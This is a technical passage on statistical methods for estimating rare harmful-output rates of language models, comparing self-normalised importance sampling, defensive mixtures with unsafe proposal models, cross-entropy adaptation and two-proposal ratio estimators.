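The numerator is the average of w(x)(h(x) − μ), which has mean zero under the proposal. The denominator is close to 1 in a large sample. Replacing it by 1 (the delta method, which approximates a ratio by a linear function) gives the variance:

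Var(μ̂) ≈ E_q[w(x)² (h(x) − μ)²]/N

A better approximation to the denominator, 1/V ≈ 1 − (V − 1), gives the leading term of the bias:

E[μ̂] − μ ≈ −E_q[w(x)² (h(x) − μ)]/N

The bias shrinks like 1/N and the standard error like 1/√N, so the bias hardly matters in large samples. For the four-output proposal, the formula gives a variance of 1.97 × 10⁻⁵/N, so a relative error of 10% takes about 493 samples, compared with 119 for the ordinary estimator and 49,900 for direct sampling. With 493 samples, the bias is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.6% of the true rate. The bias is positive because a sample with too few refusals makes the denominator too small, which raises the estimate more than an equally oversized denominator lowers it.

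Some bounds also hold at any sample size, but they are of little use for rare events. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) cites a bound of 4κ/N on the mean squared error, with κ = E_q[w²]/(E_q[w])², for any function between −1 and 1. Even with κ = 2, using this bound to guarantee a 10% error at μ = 10⁻⁶ would take 8 × 10¹⁴ samples, millions of times more than direct sampling needs. The bound is this loose because it also holds for functions that are far from zero on most outputs, while h is zero on nearly all of them. The paper's own method reduces the bias of SNIS with little extra computation, but here the bias is already small next to the standard error.

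In practice the analyst estimates the variance from the sample. For a harm indicator this takes a simple form. Let n_A be the effective sample size of the harmful samples alone, (Σw)²/Σw² with both sums over harmful samples, and let n_B be the same quantity for the harmless samples. Substituting sample averages into the variance formula and dividing by μ̂² gives

(relative error)² ≈ (1 − μ̂)² (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

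In the ten draws, n_A is 4.5 and n_B is 4.3, so the relative error is about 68%. The formula shows that a precise estimate needs many samples on both sides, with fairly even weights within each. A single effective sample size for the whole sample can't show whether both sides meet this condition. Elvira and Martino warn that a high value does not guarantee a good estimate, although a low one indicates a problem.

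### The best proposal is half harmful

The variance formula also determines the best proposal. Writing the average out as a sum, we want to minimise Σ p(x)²(h(x) − μ)²/q(x) over all distributions q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ p(x)²(h(x) − μ)²/q(x) ≥ (Σ p(x)|h(x) − μ|)²

with equality when q is proportional to p(x)|h(x) − μ|. Hesterberg derived this optimum in his 1988 thesis. On a harmful output |h − μ| is 1 − μ, and the harmful outputs have total probability μ, so together they get mass μ(1 − μ). On a harmless output |h − μ| is μ, and the harmless outputs have total probability 1 − μ, so together they also get μ(1 − μ). The best proposal therefore produces harmful outputs exactly half of the time, however rare harm is under the target. Owen's *Monte Carlo* lectures set this result as an exercise, and an online note, *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Methods*, works it out.

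With this proposal the variance is (2μ(1 − μ))²/N, so

relative error = 2(1 − μ)/√N

The number of samples needed for a given relative error does not grow as harm becomes rarer. A relative error of 10% takes 400 samples at both μ = 10⁻⁶ and μ = 10⁻⁹, where direct sampling would take 10⁸ and 10¹¹.

Using the optimal proposal requires knowing μ, as with the perfect proposal for the ordinary estimator. Someone who could sample the target's harmful and harmless outputs separately could alternate between them without knowing μ, but would still need the relative scale of the two halves to compute the weights, and that scale depends on μ. Branchini and Elvira (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers*, note that nobody can evaluate the optimal proposal even up to a constant, and they approximate it iteratively by plugging in the latest estimate of μ. They also observe that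 most work on adapting proposals ignores this optimum and aims for the target or for the ordinary estimator's optimum.

### Too much harm in the proposal

Now suppose that the proposal produces harmful outputs with probability α, and that it keeps the target's proportions within the harmful outputs and within the harmless ones. Every harmful sample then has weight μ/α and every harmless sample has weight (1 − μ)/(1 − α). Putting these into the variance formula gives

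relative variance = (1 − μ)²/(Nα(1 − α))

The corresponding formula for the ordinary estimator is (1 − α)/(Nα). The table shows how many samples each estimator needs for a relative error of 10% when μ is small.

| Share of harm in the proposal (α) | Ordinary importance sampling | SNIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 10,101 |
| 0.10 | 900 | 1,111 |
| 0.25 | 300 | 533 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.90 | 11 | 1,111 |
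| 0.99 | 1 | 10,101 |

When harm is uncommon in the proposal, the two estimators need similar numbers of samples. Raising α above 0.5 still helps the ordinary estimator but makes SNIS worse. This is because, for small μ, the ordinary estimate is proportional to the harmful fraction of the sample, k/N, whereas the SNIS estimate is proportional to the odds, k/(N − k). With α = 0.5 and 400 draws, we expect 200 harmful outputs. If there are 210, the ordinary estimate is 5% too high, and the SNIS estimate is 10.5% too high because it also divides by only 190 harmless outputs. With α = 0.99, the sample contains very few harmless outputs, so chance variation in their number changes the SNIS estimate greatly.

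The method breaks down at α = 1, where the proposal is the target restricted to harmful outputs. This proposal is perfect for the ordinary estimator, but every sample from it has h = 1, so the numerator and denominator of SNIS are equal and the estimate is 1 whatever the true rate.

Proposals just short of this can fail in the same way. With α = 0.99 and 1,000 draws, the probability that every draw is harmful, making the estimate 1, is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If μ = 10⁻⁶, this event alone makes the expected SNIS estimate at least 43 times the true rate, even though almost every individual estimate is reasonable. The delta-method formulas do not capture this bias because they apply only when the denominator is close to its mean.

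A more likely problem for language models is a proposal that rarely produces the target's most common harmless outputs. A model fine-tuned to comply with every request will seldom refuse, but refusals may make up most of the target distribution. Suppose that in the four-output example the proposal refuses with probability 0.001, gives the harmless answer with probability 0.199, and gives the two harmful answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. A sample of 100 draws has a 90% chance of containing no refusals. If it contains none, the estimate is near 0.002/(0.002 + 0.098) = 0.02. This is the harmful-output rate among non-refusals, which is ten times the rate across all outputs.

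Such a sample would have an effective sample size of about 21 out of 100, which is unremarkable. A better warning sign is the average weight, which is about 0.1 when it should be 1. Hesterberg recommends checking it, but the check requires both constants. If Z is unknown, an average weight of 0.1 could mean that Z is 0.1. So an analyst who has to use SNIS can't use the diagnostic that would most easily detect its typical failure.

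### Defensive mixtures

The standard remedy is to include the target itself in the proposal. Hesterberg's defensive mixture draws from

q(x) = λp(x) + (1 − λ)u(x)

where u is a distribution that produces the rare event often and λ is between 0 and 1. Since q(x) is at least λp(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. The variance of SNIS is then at most 1/λ times that of direct sampling.

Hesterberg tested the effect by estimating a known probability, the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326. His u was a normal distribution centred on the threshold, so half of its draws fell in the tail. He drew 40 samples per estimate and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors as a percentage of the true probability. The error for direct sampling is 157%.

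| Proposal | Ordinary importance sampling | SNIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted normal only | 26% | 203% |
| 10% target, 90% shifted normal | 27% | 49% |
| 50% target, 50% shifted normal | 36% | 40% |

Without the target in the mixture, SNIS did worse than direct sampling, even though exactly half of the proposal's mass was on the rare event. The half-and-half rule is therefore not enough, because the other half of the mass must also resemble the target, and here it didn't. Half of the target lies below zero, but only 1% of the shifted normal does, so two in three samples of size 40 contained no value below zero. Mixing in some of the target reduced the error of SNIS by a factor of four or five, but made the ordinary estimator somewhat less accurate.

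Hesterberg found that the value of λ matters little as long as it isn't close to zero. He generally used values between 0.1 and 0.5, and recommended the larger ones for SNIS.

For language models, the obvious mixture combines the original model p₀ with an unsafe model u, such as a version fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The software should choose between the two models once per output and then let the chosen model write the whole text. The proposal probability of an output is then

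q(x) = λp₀(x) + (1 − λ)u(x)

whichever model wrote it, so the analyst has to score every output under both models. Both are autoregressive, so both probabilities are exact. One could instead weight each output by the probability under the model that wrote it, but Elvira and Martino show that for ordinary importance sampling the variance is never lower that way, and the bound on the weights would no longer hold.

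When λ = 1/2, for example, a refusal with p₀(x) = 10⁻²⁰ and u(x) = 10⁻³⁵ has a weight p₀(x)/q(x) of almost exactly 2. A harmful answer with p₀(x) = 10⁻⁶⁰ and u(x) = 10⁻⁵² has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. No output can have a weight above 2, however long it is.

Mixing the models' next-token probabilities at every step would give a different proposal with a much weaker bound on the weight. Each step could multiply the weight by up to 2, so the bound for a 100-token output would be 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰.

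The targets that require SNIS have the form p₀(x)g(x)/Z, where Z is the average of g under p₀. Their normalised weights are at most g_max/(λZ), where g_max is the largest value of g, so the mixture works well when g is never much larger than its average. In the earlier example of a reward-trained optimum, g was at most 148.4 and Z was 148.1, so with λ = 1/2 the weights are at most about 2.004. For a power distribution, g could be a million times its average for some outputs, and with the same λ the bound would be two million, which is too large to be of much use.

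### A filtered system

The filter from the previous section is a favourable case, because g(x) = f(x) is either 1 or 0 and its average Z, the pass rate, was 95%. The unnormalised weight is

w̃(x) = p₀(x)f(x)/(½p₀(x) + ½u(x))

and the estimate is the total weight of the harmful outputs that pass, divided by the total weight of all outputs that pass. Rejected outputs have weight zero. The analyst doesn't need to know the pass rate, and all the samples come from one mixture.

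Suppose that half of the unsafe model's outputs are harmful and pass the filter. The original model almost never produces such outputs, so the mixture produces them with probability α ≈ 1/4. If the mixture also keeps the target's proportions both among these outputs and among all others, the formula gives a relative variance of 1/(N × ¼ × ¾) = 5.33/N, and a 10% relative error requires about 530 samples. Direct sampling would require about 10⁸ samples, because the harmful-output rate in that example is roughly one in a million.

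The assumption about proportions matters fairly little for harmless outputs, because the original model supplies them. Even if the unsafe model's harmless answers look nothing like the target's, the number of samples rises only to about 600. If the filter rejects 90% of the unsafe model's harmful outputs, however, only 5% of that model's outputs are both harmful and delivered, and a 10% error requires about 4,200 samples. Drawing from the original model less often, about 18% of the time, reduces this to about 3,000.

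Hesterberg also recommends fixing the number of draws from each component in advance. In the case that needed 530 samples, drawing exactly half of the outputs from each model lowers the number needed to about 360. This is below the earlier minimum of 400 because that minimum assumes independent draws from a single distribution.

All these figures assume that the unsafe model produces harmful outputs in the same proportions as the target, and the defensive mixture gives little protection if it doesn't. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer equally often, and the unsafe model gives only one of them. The other kind can then appear only among draws from the original model, each of which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of producing it. A sample of 530 has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of containing it. Almost every estimate will therefore be about half the true rate, and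 the standard error will not reflect this bias. In the rare sample that does contain the missing kind, its weight is about 2 and the estimate jumps to around 0.004. The variance is still guaranteed to be at most twice that of direct sampling, but at μ = 10⁻⁶ that means reducing the error to 10% could take 2 × 10⁸ samples.

Using several unsafe models, each trained or steered towards a different kind of harm, would reduce this risk. Hesterberg's main application, a power company's oil stocks, shows how much such a mixture can improve efficiency. He estimated the probability, about 0.003, of a winter shortage that could arise from bad conditions in any combination of three months. With half of the draws from the target and half from one tilted distribution, in which high demand and low supply were more common, SNIS was 11.8 times as efficient as direct sampling. When he replaced the tilted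 distribution with seven, one for each combination of months, SNIS was 50 times as efficient. The ordinary estimator was 12.3 and 55 times as efficient, so normalising lost little efficiency with a defensive mixture.

The same samples also gave useful estimates of quantities that did not depend only on rare events. One was the expected total cost of holding oil and of shortages. For this quantity, SNIS with the seven distributions was 2.85 times as efficient as direct sampling, while the ordinary estimator was only 0.42 times as efficient. For a language model, one weighted sample could similarly give estimates of the harmful-output rate, the refusal rate and the average answer length.

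The same sample of outputs could also be used for several targets. A developer choosing between ten thresholds for the safety filter has ten different targets, each with its own pass rate. The outputs, their probabilities under both models and the judge's verdicts stay the same, so the analyst only has to recompute which outputs pass. The ten unknown normalising constants cancel without further sampling.

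### The minimum error

The main theoretical objection to SNIS is that no single proposal can make its error arbitrarily small. Branchini and Elvira (2024), in *Generalizing Self-Normalized Importance Sampling with Couplings*, give (E_p|h − μ|)² as the general lower bound on the asymptotic variance. For a harm indicator, this bound is (2μ(1 − μ))². *Computationally Efficient Nonparametric Importance Sampling* (2008) stated that SNIS cannot have zero variance unless the function being averaged is constant. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, stresses that even an ideal adaptive method would face this limit. With the ordinary estimator, by contrast, each improvement in the proposal can bring the error closer to zero.

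Hesterberg recommended the ordinary estimator for small probabilities for a different reason: SNIS is too sensitive to the weights of samples outside the rare event, as it was to the extra refusal in the ten draws. But the ordinary estimator requires knowing the normalising constants. When they are unknown, estimators that use separate proposals for the numerator and the denominator can avoid the limit. Fixing the number of draws from each part of a defensive mixture is a step towards such an estimator.

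For harmful-output rates, the limit on SNIS's precision is a minor drawback. An error of 10% takes at least 400 samples, which is 120,000 tokens at 300 tokens per output. Few decisions about releasing a model depend on whether the rate is 1.0 or 1.1 in a million, and the judge's errors may well be larger than that difference. The limit matters more when someone needs high precision, for example to compare two versions of a model whose rates differ by 2%. An error of 1% on each rate takes at least 40,000 samples with SNIS, but about 1,100 with the ordinary estimator if 90% of the proposal's outputs are harmful and occur in the same proportions as the target's harmful outputs. If the proposal is an unsafe model whose harmful answers differ from the target's, either estimator's error can be far above these figures.

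## Adapting the proposal when the constant is unknown

The optimal proposal for SNIS is proportional to p(x)|h(x) − μ|, so it depends on μ, the rate that the analyst wants to estimate. The unknown normalising constant doesn't matter here, because replacing p with p̃ leaves the proposal unchanged. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (2019) suggests using optimal proposals like this one as targets for adaptive methods, which start from a poor proposal and improve it with the samples they draw.

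### Sample, weight, refit

Adaptive importance sampling repeatedly draws outputs from the current proposal q_t, gives each one the weight w̃ = p̃/q_t, and uses the weighted outputs to choose the next proposal. After the last round, it computes the estimate from a fresh sample or from all the rounds together. *Gradient-based Adaptive Importance Samplers* (Elvira, Chouzenoux and colleagues, 2022) sorts existing algorithms by how they update the proposal. Some match the proposal's mean and covariance to those of the weighted sample. Others resample points in proportion to their weights and centre new proposals on them. Still others move the proposals with a Markov chain or along the gradient of the target density.

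The choice of distribution to approximate matters more here than the method of refitting the proposal. Many schemes approximate the target. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026), for example, uses only SNIS in its experiments and fits proposals to the target. This is sensible for averages of ordinary functions, but for a rare event, a proposal that fits the target perfectly is equivalent to direct sampling. Rare-event methods usually approximate p(x)h(x)/μ instead, which is the optimal proposal for the ordinary estimator.

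### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts with a family of proposals q_θ, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and looks for the member closest to q⋆ = ph/μ in KL divergence:

KL(q⋆, q_θ) = E_q⋆[log q⋆(x)] − E_q⋆[log q_θ(x)]

Only the last term depends on θ. As an average over the current proposal, it equals (1/μ) E_q_t[w(x)h(x) log q_θ(x)]. The factor 1/μ has no effect on which θ is best, so the method can ignore it. Replacing the average by a sample gives the update:

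θ_{t+1} = the θ that maximises Σ w̃(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) log q_θ(xᵢ)

The adapted proposal is a maximum-likelihood fit to the harmful samples, with each sample counted in proportion to its importance weight. For a normal proposal, the new mean is the weighted average of the harmful samples.

If the first sample contains no harm, the sum is zero for every θ and the update is undefined. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (2022) describes this problem for failures of networks, where most of the indicators in an early sample are zero. The usual remedy needs a graded score S(x), with harm defined as S(x) ≥ γ. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) sets out the multi-level version:

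1. Draw K samples from q_t and compute their scores.
2. Set a temporary threshold γ_t at the score that a fraction ρ of the samples reach, or at γ if that is lower.
3. Refit θ with the update above, counting every sample with S(x) ≥ γ_t as if it were harmful.
4. Repeat until γ_t equals γ, then draw the final sample.

Typical values of ρ are 5–10%.

Suppose the target is a standard normal distribution and the event is a value above 4.75, which has a probability of one in a million. Let the proposal be a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean, and let ρ be 10%. With very large samples, the thresholds are 1.28, 3.04, 4.60 and 4.75, and the proposal's mean moves from 0 to 1.75, then 3.32, 4.80 and 4.95. After four rounds, 58% of the draws are above 4.75.

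An unknown constant doesn't affect any of these steps, because the thresholds depend only on the scores and multiplying every weight by the same factor doesn't change the best θ. *Convergence rates for optimised adaptive importance samplers* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for methods that adapt by minimising the variance of the weights, although self-normalising biases their gradient estimates.

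The proposal can be updated without knowing the constant, but the ordinary final estimate requires it. In the four-output example, the ten draws included two vague harmful answers and three detailed ones. If the family contains every distribution over the four outputs, the update gives the vague answer a probability of 0.01/0.0175 = 4/7 and the detailed one 3/7. Weights that are ten times too large would give the same probabilities, but the ordinary estimate from a new sample would still be wrong by the missing factor. An analyst who doesn't know the constant would have to use SNIS, which would always estimate the harmful-output rate as 1 because every output drawn from this proposal is harmful.

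### The wrong optimum for SNIS

For a harm indicator, the proposal proportional to p|h| is far from optimal for SNIS, although Elvira and colleagues state that it is approximately optimal for SNIS as well as for the ordinary estimator. Replacing |h − μ| with |h| barely changes the factor on harmful outputs, from 1 − μ to 1, but it changes the factor on harmless outputs from μ to 0. Although μ is tiny, harmless outputs make up nearly all of the target distribution, so this change removes half of the optimal proposal's mass.

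The approximation works for functions whose positive and negative values nearly cancel, because μ is then small compared with the average of |h|, but for an indicator the two are equal.

The final proposal in the normal example is less extreme but has the same weakness as Hesterberg's shifted normal. It puts 42% of its draws outside the event, but only about one draw in 2.7 million falls below zero, where half of the target lies.

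A simple correction is to mix the cross-entropy optimum with the target:

q(x) = ½ p(x) + ½ p(x)h(x)/μ

For μ = 10⁻⁶, this mixture agrees with the SNIS optimum to about one part in a million. Branchini and Elvira object to an earlier method that uses such a mixture, because the true optimum involves a subtraction rather than an addition. The difference can matter for general functions but is negligible for a rare indicator.

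An analyst can therefore fit a proposal by cross-entropy without knowing μ, and draw half of the final sample from the target, as in Hesterberg's defensive mixture. In the four-output example, an equal mixture of the target and the refitted proposal needs about 424 samples for a 10% error, close to the minimum of 398. For a target of the form p₀g/Z, the analyst would draw that half from the original model p₀.

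### A Markov chain for the SNIS optimum

The adaptive nested self-normalised importance sampler (AN-SNIS) of Branchini and Elvira requires only p̃. It replaces the μ in the optimal proposal with the latest estimate and samples from the result with a Markov chain. The analyst first chooses the number of rounds T, the number of steps J per round, a starting output and a pilot estimate m of the harmful-output rate. Each round then has four steps:

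1. Set the chain's target to p̃(x)|h(x) − m|.
2. From the current output x, propose a random change to y, and accept it with probability min(1, p̃(y)|h(y) − m| / (p̃(x)|h(x) − m|)). After a rejection, x counts again. The constant Z cancels in the ratio. Repeat this step J times.
3. Give each output in the chain the weight 1/|h(x) − m|, which is p̃(x) divided by the chain's target.
4. Compute the SNIS estimate from these weights. This estimate becomes m in the next round, and the chain continues from its last output.

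The final answer is the average of the T estimates. The algorithm discards early steps only in the first round.

For a harm indicator, the weights take just two values, 1/(1 − m) for harmful outputs and 1/m for harmless ones. If k of the J outputs are harmful, the new estimate is

km / (km + (J − k)(1 − m)) ≈ m × k/(J − k)

Each round therefore multiplies the old estimate by the ratio of harmful to harmless outputs in the chain. When m is already correct, half of the outputs in a long chain are harmful, so the estimate does not change.

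Branchini and Elvira tested the method on Bayesian linear regression by estimating the predicted probability density of a new observation, for which a formula gives the exact answer. They compared AN-SNIS with two other SNIS estimators, one sampling from p and the other from the distribution proportional to p|h|, and gave all three the same Markov chain settings. In two dimensions, AN-SNIS had a clearly lower relative error over 75 repetitions. They also reported results in 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, with sample sizes that grew with the dimension, up to about 1.8 million.

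These tests favour the method in several ways. Both comparison distributions are normal, the averaged function is smooth, and none of the events is rare. The pilot estimate came from a slightly perturbed version of the ordinary estimator's optimal proposal, which nobody would have for a language model. The paper also reports that for other variances, either the results were similar or all the methods performed equally poorly.

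### Starting from a bad estimate

A poor pilot estimate costs less than one might expect. Suppose m = cμ, with both small. The chain's target then gives harmful outputs a total mass close to μ and harmless outputs a mass close to cμ, so the harmful share is 1/(1 + c). Putting this share into the variance formula for SNIS gives

relative variance ≈ (1 + c)²/(cN)

for N independent draws.

| Pilot estimate ÷ true rate (c) | Harmful share of the chain's target | Independent draws for a 10% error |
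| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99% | 10,201 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1,210 |
| 1 | 50% | 400 |
| 10 | 9% | 1,210 |
| 100 | 1% | 10,201 |

A pilot estimate that is ten times too high or too low roughly triples the variance. But after 1,210 independent draws, the new estimate is typically within about 10% of the truth, and a 10% error raises the next round's variance by only about 0.2%. The published algorithm includes the first round in its average. Branchini and Elvira mention using only the final round instead, which seems better when the pilot is poor.

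A pilot estimate of zero is much worse, and direct sampling usually gives zero when harm is rare. The next target is p̃h, which contains only harmful outputs, so SNIS gives 1. With m = 1, the following target contains only harmless outputs, so SNIS gives 0. The estimates would alternate between 1 and 0 even with perfect sampling in every round.

Setting a positive minimum for m avoids this. If the pilot had 10,000 draws and the analyst replaces the zero with 1/10,000, m is 10⁻⁴, and c is 100 when μ = 10⁻⁶. The next round then needs 10,201 independent draws for a 10% error, still about ten thousand times fewer than direct sampling needs.

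### Crossing between harmful and harmless outputs

It is difficult to get nearly independent draws from the chain. Suppose μ = m = 10⁻⁶ and the chain proposes each new output by sampling afresh from the target model, then applies the standard acceptance rule for such proposals. Starting from a harmless output, it needs a million proposals on average to find a harmful one. It then accepts each harmless proposal with probability about one in a million, so it takes about another million steps to leave. One round trip therefore takes about two million samples, and direct sampling would find two harmful outputs on average in the same number.

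Making small changes to the current text doesn't solve this. The factor |h(x) − m| is the same for a firm refusal as for an answer one sentence away from being harmful, so it doesn't guide the chain toward harmful outputs. The chain moves among harmless outputs according to p̃ until it happens to reach a harmful one. To get there, it may also have to pass through incoherent text, which is very improbable under p̃.

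Even a graded score may not be enough. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested Dorman and colleagues' score-guided Markov chain method on events whose probabilities they had verified. The method found no instances of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its reliance on local changes.

Rare crossings make the estimate unreliable as well as slow. If a chain of 1,000 steps moves from harmless to harmful outputs only once, the new estimate is about nine times the old one when the move comes after 100 steps, and about a ninth of the old one when it comes after 900. The size of the change depends on when the chain crosses and hardly at all on the true rate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) similarly warns that the variance of multilevel splitting, another rare-event method, depends on how well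 its Metropolis–Hastings steps mix.

An unsafe version of the model could propose whole harmful answers, which would make crossings common. But an analyst who has such a model can use it directly in a defensive mixture, which gives independent samples and needs no pilot estimate. AN-SNIS is therefore attractive mainly when good Markov chain moves are available but good proposals aren't, which seems less likely for language models than the reverse.

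### Adaptation in high dimension

Adaptive methods can work well when a graded score exists, as research on engineering failures shows. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines intermediate thresholds with several normal proposals. Each proposal is refitted to the samples nearest to it, and the weights use the density of the whole mixture. On a system with four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, the method found all four regions, with a typical error of 4.5% in its better runs. The earlier cross-entropy population method found only two, and its error with the same number of proposals and samples was about 450%.

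In 80 dimensions, the average estimate was 2.13 × 10⁻⁴ against a true value of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, and the estimates varied by 6.5% between runs. Each run used 15,000 draws per round for seven to nine rounds. The gain over direct sampling was modest, since direct sampling with the same total number of draws would have had a relative error of 18–20%.

More flexible proposals have since improved on this. In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) pass normal distributions through an invertible neural network whose output density can be computed exactly. The yes/no failure indicator provides little or no gradient early in training, so they replace it with a smooth function of the score that they gradually sharpen. A penalty on overlap keeps the mixture components apart. On a 300-dimensional problem with a failure probability of 3.71 × 10⁻⁷, the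 estimates averaged 3.59 × 10⁻⁷ and had a relative standard deviation of 13% after 72,000 evaluations. Direct sampling would need about 160 million evaluations for the same precision.

The number of components still had to suit the problem. On a two-dimensional event with four separate regions, two components gave errors of 38–51% even with large training batches, while four components gave errors of 1.4–3.3%. Both methods also compute their final estimates with the ordinary estimator and an exactly known input density, so their results are weak evidence of how SNIS would perform with the same proposals.

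*Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (Beh, Morio and Simatos, 2026) explains why the basic cross-entropy method breaks down in high dimension. The paper studies the step that estimates the covariance of a normal target restricted to an event. The estimate is accurate only if the sample size divided by the dimension d grows faster than the largest weight. In unfavourable cases, the required sample size grows roughly like d^(1/λ), where λ is the proposal's smallest variance in any direction and the target's variance is 1. For d = 100, this expression is 10⁴ when λ = 0.5 and 10⁸ when λ = 0.25. These figures illustrate the growth rate and are not exact requirements, but they show that a narrow proposal may make the next refit much less accurate even if it is closer to the optimum.

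The theorem assumes that the event's probability stays away from zero as the dimension grows, and Beh and colleagues describe what happens when it approaches zero as essentially unknown. Their simulations include rare events, with probabilities from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ in 100 and 334 dimensions. The standard method either failed to converge or had errors close to 100%. In 334 dimensions, it had to estimate a covariance matrix with about 56,000 separate entries from 5,000 samples. Updating the variance only in the direction of the current mean gave satisfactory results on two of the three problems. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) instead sets a minimum variance to stop the proposal from collapsing onto a small part of the event.

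### Refitting a language model

The cross-entropy update applies directly to text. The log-probability of an output is the sum of its token log-probabilities, so the update amounts to fine-tuning a model on its harmful samples, with each sample's loss multiplied by its weight. But a model with billions of parameters can fit a few heavily weighted answers almost perfectly and produce little else. Angell and colleagues avoid this by using the cross-entropy objective to choose only three settings of a steered model. This resembles the one-direction update of Beh and colleagues, although their theorem concerns normal distributions and gives no sample size for text.

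Intermediate thresholds are harder to transfer because they need a score that ranks harmless outputs by how close they are to harm. The ideal score for a partial output is the probability that it will end in harm. As Yang and colleagues point out, this score is μ before the first token, and afterwards computing it requires a sum over all continuations. Learning the score from ordinary samples is also hard, since only a fraction μ of them are harmful. Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal on a differentiable substitute for the event.

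A judge's score can be too coarse to set a useful temporary threshold, as with the five-level judge of Angell and colleagues. If more than 90% of the outputs score 0 and ρ is 10%, the temporary threshold is also 0. Every output passes, so the refit fits the proposal to the original target instead of shifting it towards harmful outputs. A finer score, such as the judge's own probability that an answer is harmful, might help if it distinguishes between refusals.

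Text also can't be varied continuously, so a normal proposal distribution can't shift gradually towards the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives this as a reason for running adaptive sampling on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than on its text.

Missing separate regions is as much a risk for text as for engineering systems. If an early sample contains only one of two kinds of harmful answer, refitting the proposal makes that kind more likely to appear in the next round and usually makes the other less likely. This is another reason to start from several unsafe models.

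## The case for estimating two constants separately

However good its proposal is, SNIS can't push the relative error for a rare harm below about 2/√N. The limit exists because SNIS uses one sample to estimate two totals. Write Z_A for the unnormalised mass of the harmful outputs and Z for the mass of all outputs:

Z_A = Σ p̃(x) h(x), Z = Σ p̃(x), μ = Z_A/Z

Z_A is itself a normalising constant, the one that turns p̃h into a probability distribution over harmful outputs. The harmful-output rate is therefore a ratio of two constants, and nothing forces an analyst to estimate them from the same draws. One can take N₁ outputs xᵢ from a proposal q₁ that concentrates on harm, take N₂ outputs yⱼ from a proposal q₂ that resembles the whole target, and divide:

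μ̂ = [(1/N₁) Σ p̃(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)/q₁(xᵢ)] / [(1/N₂) Σ p̃(yⱼ)/q₂(yⱼ)]

Branchini and Elvira trace the use of two proposals back to a 1987 paper by Goyal and colleagues. Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020), in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, worked out why it can beat SNIS. The top and the bottom are each an ordinary importance sampling estimate of a positive quantity, so each has a proposal with zero variance. If q₁ is proportional to p̃h, every weight in the numerator equals Z_A. If q₂ is the target, every weight in the denominator equals Z. One draw from each then gives μ exactly. (For functions that take both signs, Rainforth and colleagues split the numerator into a positive and a negative part, so they need three draws.)

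These perfect proposals are not available in practice, but they are easier to aim for than the optimal SNIS proposal because neither formula contains μ. An adaptive method such as cross-entropy can fit q₁ to p̃h and q₂ to p̃ in two separate runs.

Using different proposals for the numerator and denominator requires the analyst to know the ratio of their normalising constants. Otherwise, the estimate is wrong by a factor of that ratio. SNIS doesn't have this requirement because it uses the same proposal in both places, so an unknown constant cancels. Autoregressive proposals meet the requirement because their probabilities are exact, but a Markov chain that samples from an unnormalised density doesn't.

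In the four-output example the scores are 1800, 196, 3 and 1, so Z_A = 4 and Z = 2000. The refitted proposal from the previous section produces only the two harmful answers, with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7, which made it useless for SNIS. It works well as q₁, because its weights are 5.25 and 2.33 and their mean under q₁ is 4. q₂ can be a rough imitation of the target, with probabilities 0.8, 0.19, 0.005 and 0.005. Twenty draws from each proposal, 40 in total, give a relative error of about 10%. SNIS needs 398 draws to do the same with its best possible proposal.

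### Where the saving comes from

When the two samples are independent, their relative variances simply add:

relative variance ≈ ρ₁²/N₁ + ρ₂²/N₂

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the relative errors of a single draw in the numerator and the denominator. Rainforth and colleagues show that the best split of a fixed budget makes N₁ and N₂ proportional to ρ₁ and ρ₂, so the constant that is harder to estimate gets more draws.

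Branchini and Elvira give a more general formula that covers SNIS as well. Write p_A for the target restricted to harmful outputs, and χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(x)²/q(x) − 1 for the chi-squared divergence, which equals the relative variance of a single importance weight. For N pairs of draws (x, y) and a harm indicator, their formula becomes

relative variance ≈ [χ²(p_A‖q₁) + χ²(p‖q₂) − 2(C − 1)]/N

where C is the average product of the two normalised weights, p_A(x)/q₁(x) and p(y)/q₂(y). The last term is a covariance. If the numerator and the denominator tend to be too large together, C is above 1 and the errors partly cancel in the ratio.

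SNIS is the special case in which x and y are the same draw. This is the wrong kind of dependence for a rare harm, because a harmful draw raises the numerator and adds almost nothing to the denominator, while a harmless draw does the reverse, so C is close to 0. With the optimal half-harmful proposal, both divergences are 1 and the formula gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, matching the SNIS limit of 4/N.

All of the reduction in error comes from making q₁ and q₂ different. Drawing two independent samples from that same half-harmful proposal gives C = 1 and a relative variance of 2/N, but each pair takes two draws, so the error for a given number of draws is the same as before.

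SNIS is the better choice for some quantities, such as the share of harmless outputs. Rainforth and colleagues point out that when the function is nearly constant, the errors in the numerator and denominator are almost proportional, so using the same sample for both cancels most of the error. An indicator of rare harm is very far from constant, so this advantage does not apply to it.

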